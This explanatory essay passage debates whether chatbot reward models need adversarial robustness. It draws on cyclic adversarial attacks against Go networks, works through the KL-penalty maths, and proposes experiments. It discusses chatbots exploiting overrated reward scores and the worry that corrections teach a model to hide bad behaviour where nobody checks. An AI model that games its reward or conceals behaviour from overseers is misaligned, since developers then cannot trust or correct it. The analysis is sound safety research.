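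Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) later combined the two designs in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, this reduced the probability of a successful cyclic attack from 70.4% to 23.9%. The result is promising, but they did not train a new adversary against the combined network, and the first two defences in the table had also worked well against known attacks. The network also learned from a million human games, so the study doesn't test whether the new design would fix a program trained by self-play.

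### Whether ordinary training tolerates reward errors

A critic in an online discussion of FAR AI's essay argued that a chatbot's reward model doesn't need adversarial robustness, because it only has to be right on average about the answers the chatbot currently gives. If the chatbot starts giving answers that the reward model overrates, people will see them and mark them down, which will correct the reward model. The reward model may still misjudge other answers, but this does no harm until training leads the chatbot to give them.

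On this view, a fragile reward model mainly means developers need more human feedback. The critic expected larger models to need less feedback for the same improvement, as they have so far, and thought the remaining errors would usually make a chatbot less useful rather than dangerous.

Developers also usually penalise the chatbot for moving too far from its starting point. Training then maximises

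$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[R(a)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here R(a) is the reward model's score for answer a, π is the chatbot's current distribution over answers, and π₀ is its original one. The KL divergence measures how far π is from π₀, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best π multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(R(a)/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

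Suppose that one answer in 1,000 is overrated by an amount Δ and all the others have equal scores. After training, the share of overrated answers is

$$\frac{0.001\,e^{\Delta/\beta}}{0.999 + 0.001\,e^{\Delta/\beta}}$$

This is 0.7% if Δ is 2β, 12.9% if Δ is 5β, and 95.7% if Δ is 10β. A strong penalty can therefore make moderate reward errors almost harmless, as the critic expects. It can't do the same for extreme errors unless developers make it so strong that the chatbot also learns little from correct scores.

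One of the essay's authors accepted much of this, including that regular human feedback and the penalty make training more tolerant of errors, but he doubted that people could provide corrections fast enough. Teaching a model to do something better than any human example may take far more training than bringing out an ability it already has, which gives the model more opportunity to find errors. He also worried that once training has rewarded bad behaviour, later corrections might teach the model to hide the behaviour instead of stopping it. The critic conceded that training would probably fail if developers neither collected new human feedback during training nor used a very strong penalty.

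The Go results support the essay on one point. Correcting a model against the attacks found so far, even nine times, did not stop the next adversary from finding a variation. But the adversaries had no penalty for straying from normal play, and most chatbots have a similar one. Finding new attacks also took much more computing power than correcting the model against known ones, 18 times as much in the nine-round defence.

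### Evidence that would separate the two views

The most direct test would be to train chatbots of increasing size and count how many human corrections each needs to keep improving. If the critic is right, the number will fall, or at least stay manageable, as models grow. If FAR AI is right, it will rise steeply when the tasks go beyond what people can demonstrate. The people judging the answers would need a reliable way to check them, such as problems with known solutions that the reward model has not seen. Otherwise, an error that fools both them and the reward model would look like progress.

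If later errors are unrelated to the ones people have corrected and become less serious, ordinary feedback is probably working. If new versions of the same error keep appearing in training, as they did with the cyclic attack, the corrections aren't generalising.

A further experiment, based on a procedure in the paper's discussion, could address its concern about hidden behaviour. Each time people correct the reward model, developers could return one chatbot to a checkpoint from before it learned to exploit the error, then retrain it with the corrected scores. A second chatbot would simply continue training after each correction. If both end up behaving equally well, including in situations the reward model never scored, then reward errors mostly waste time and feedback. If the second chatbot still exploits old errors where nobody is checking, a later correction does not undo the harm.
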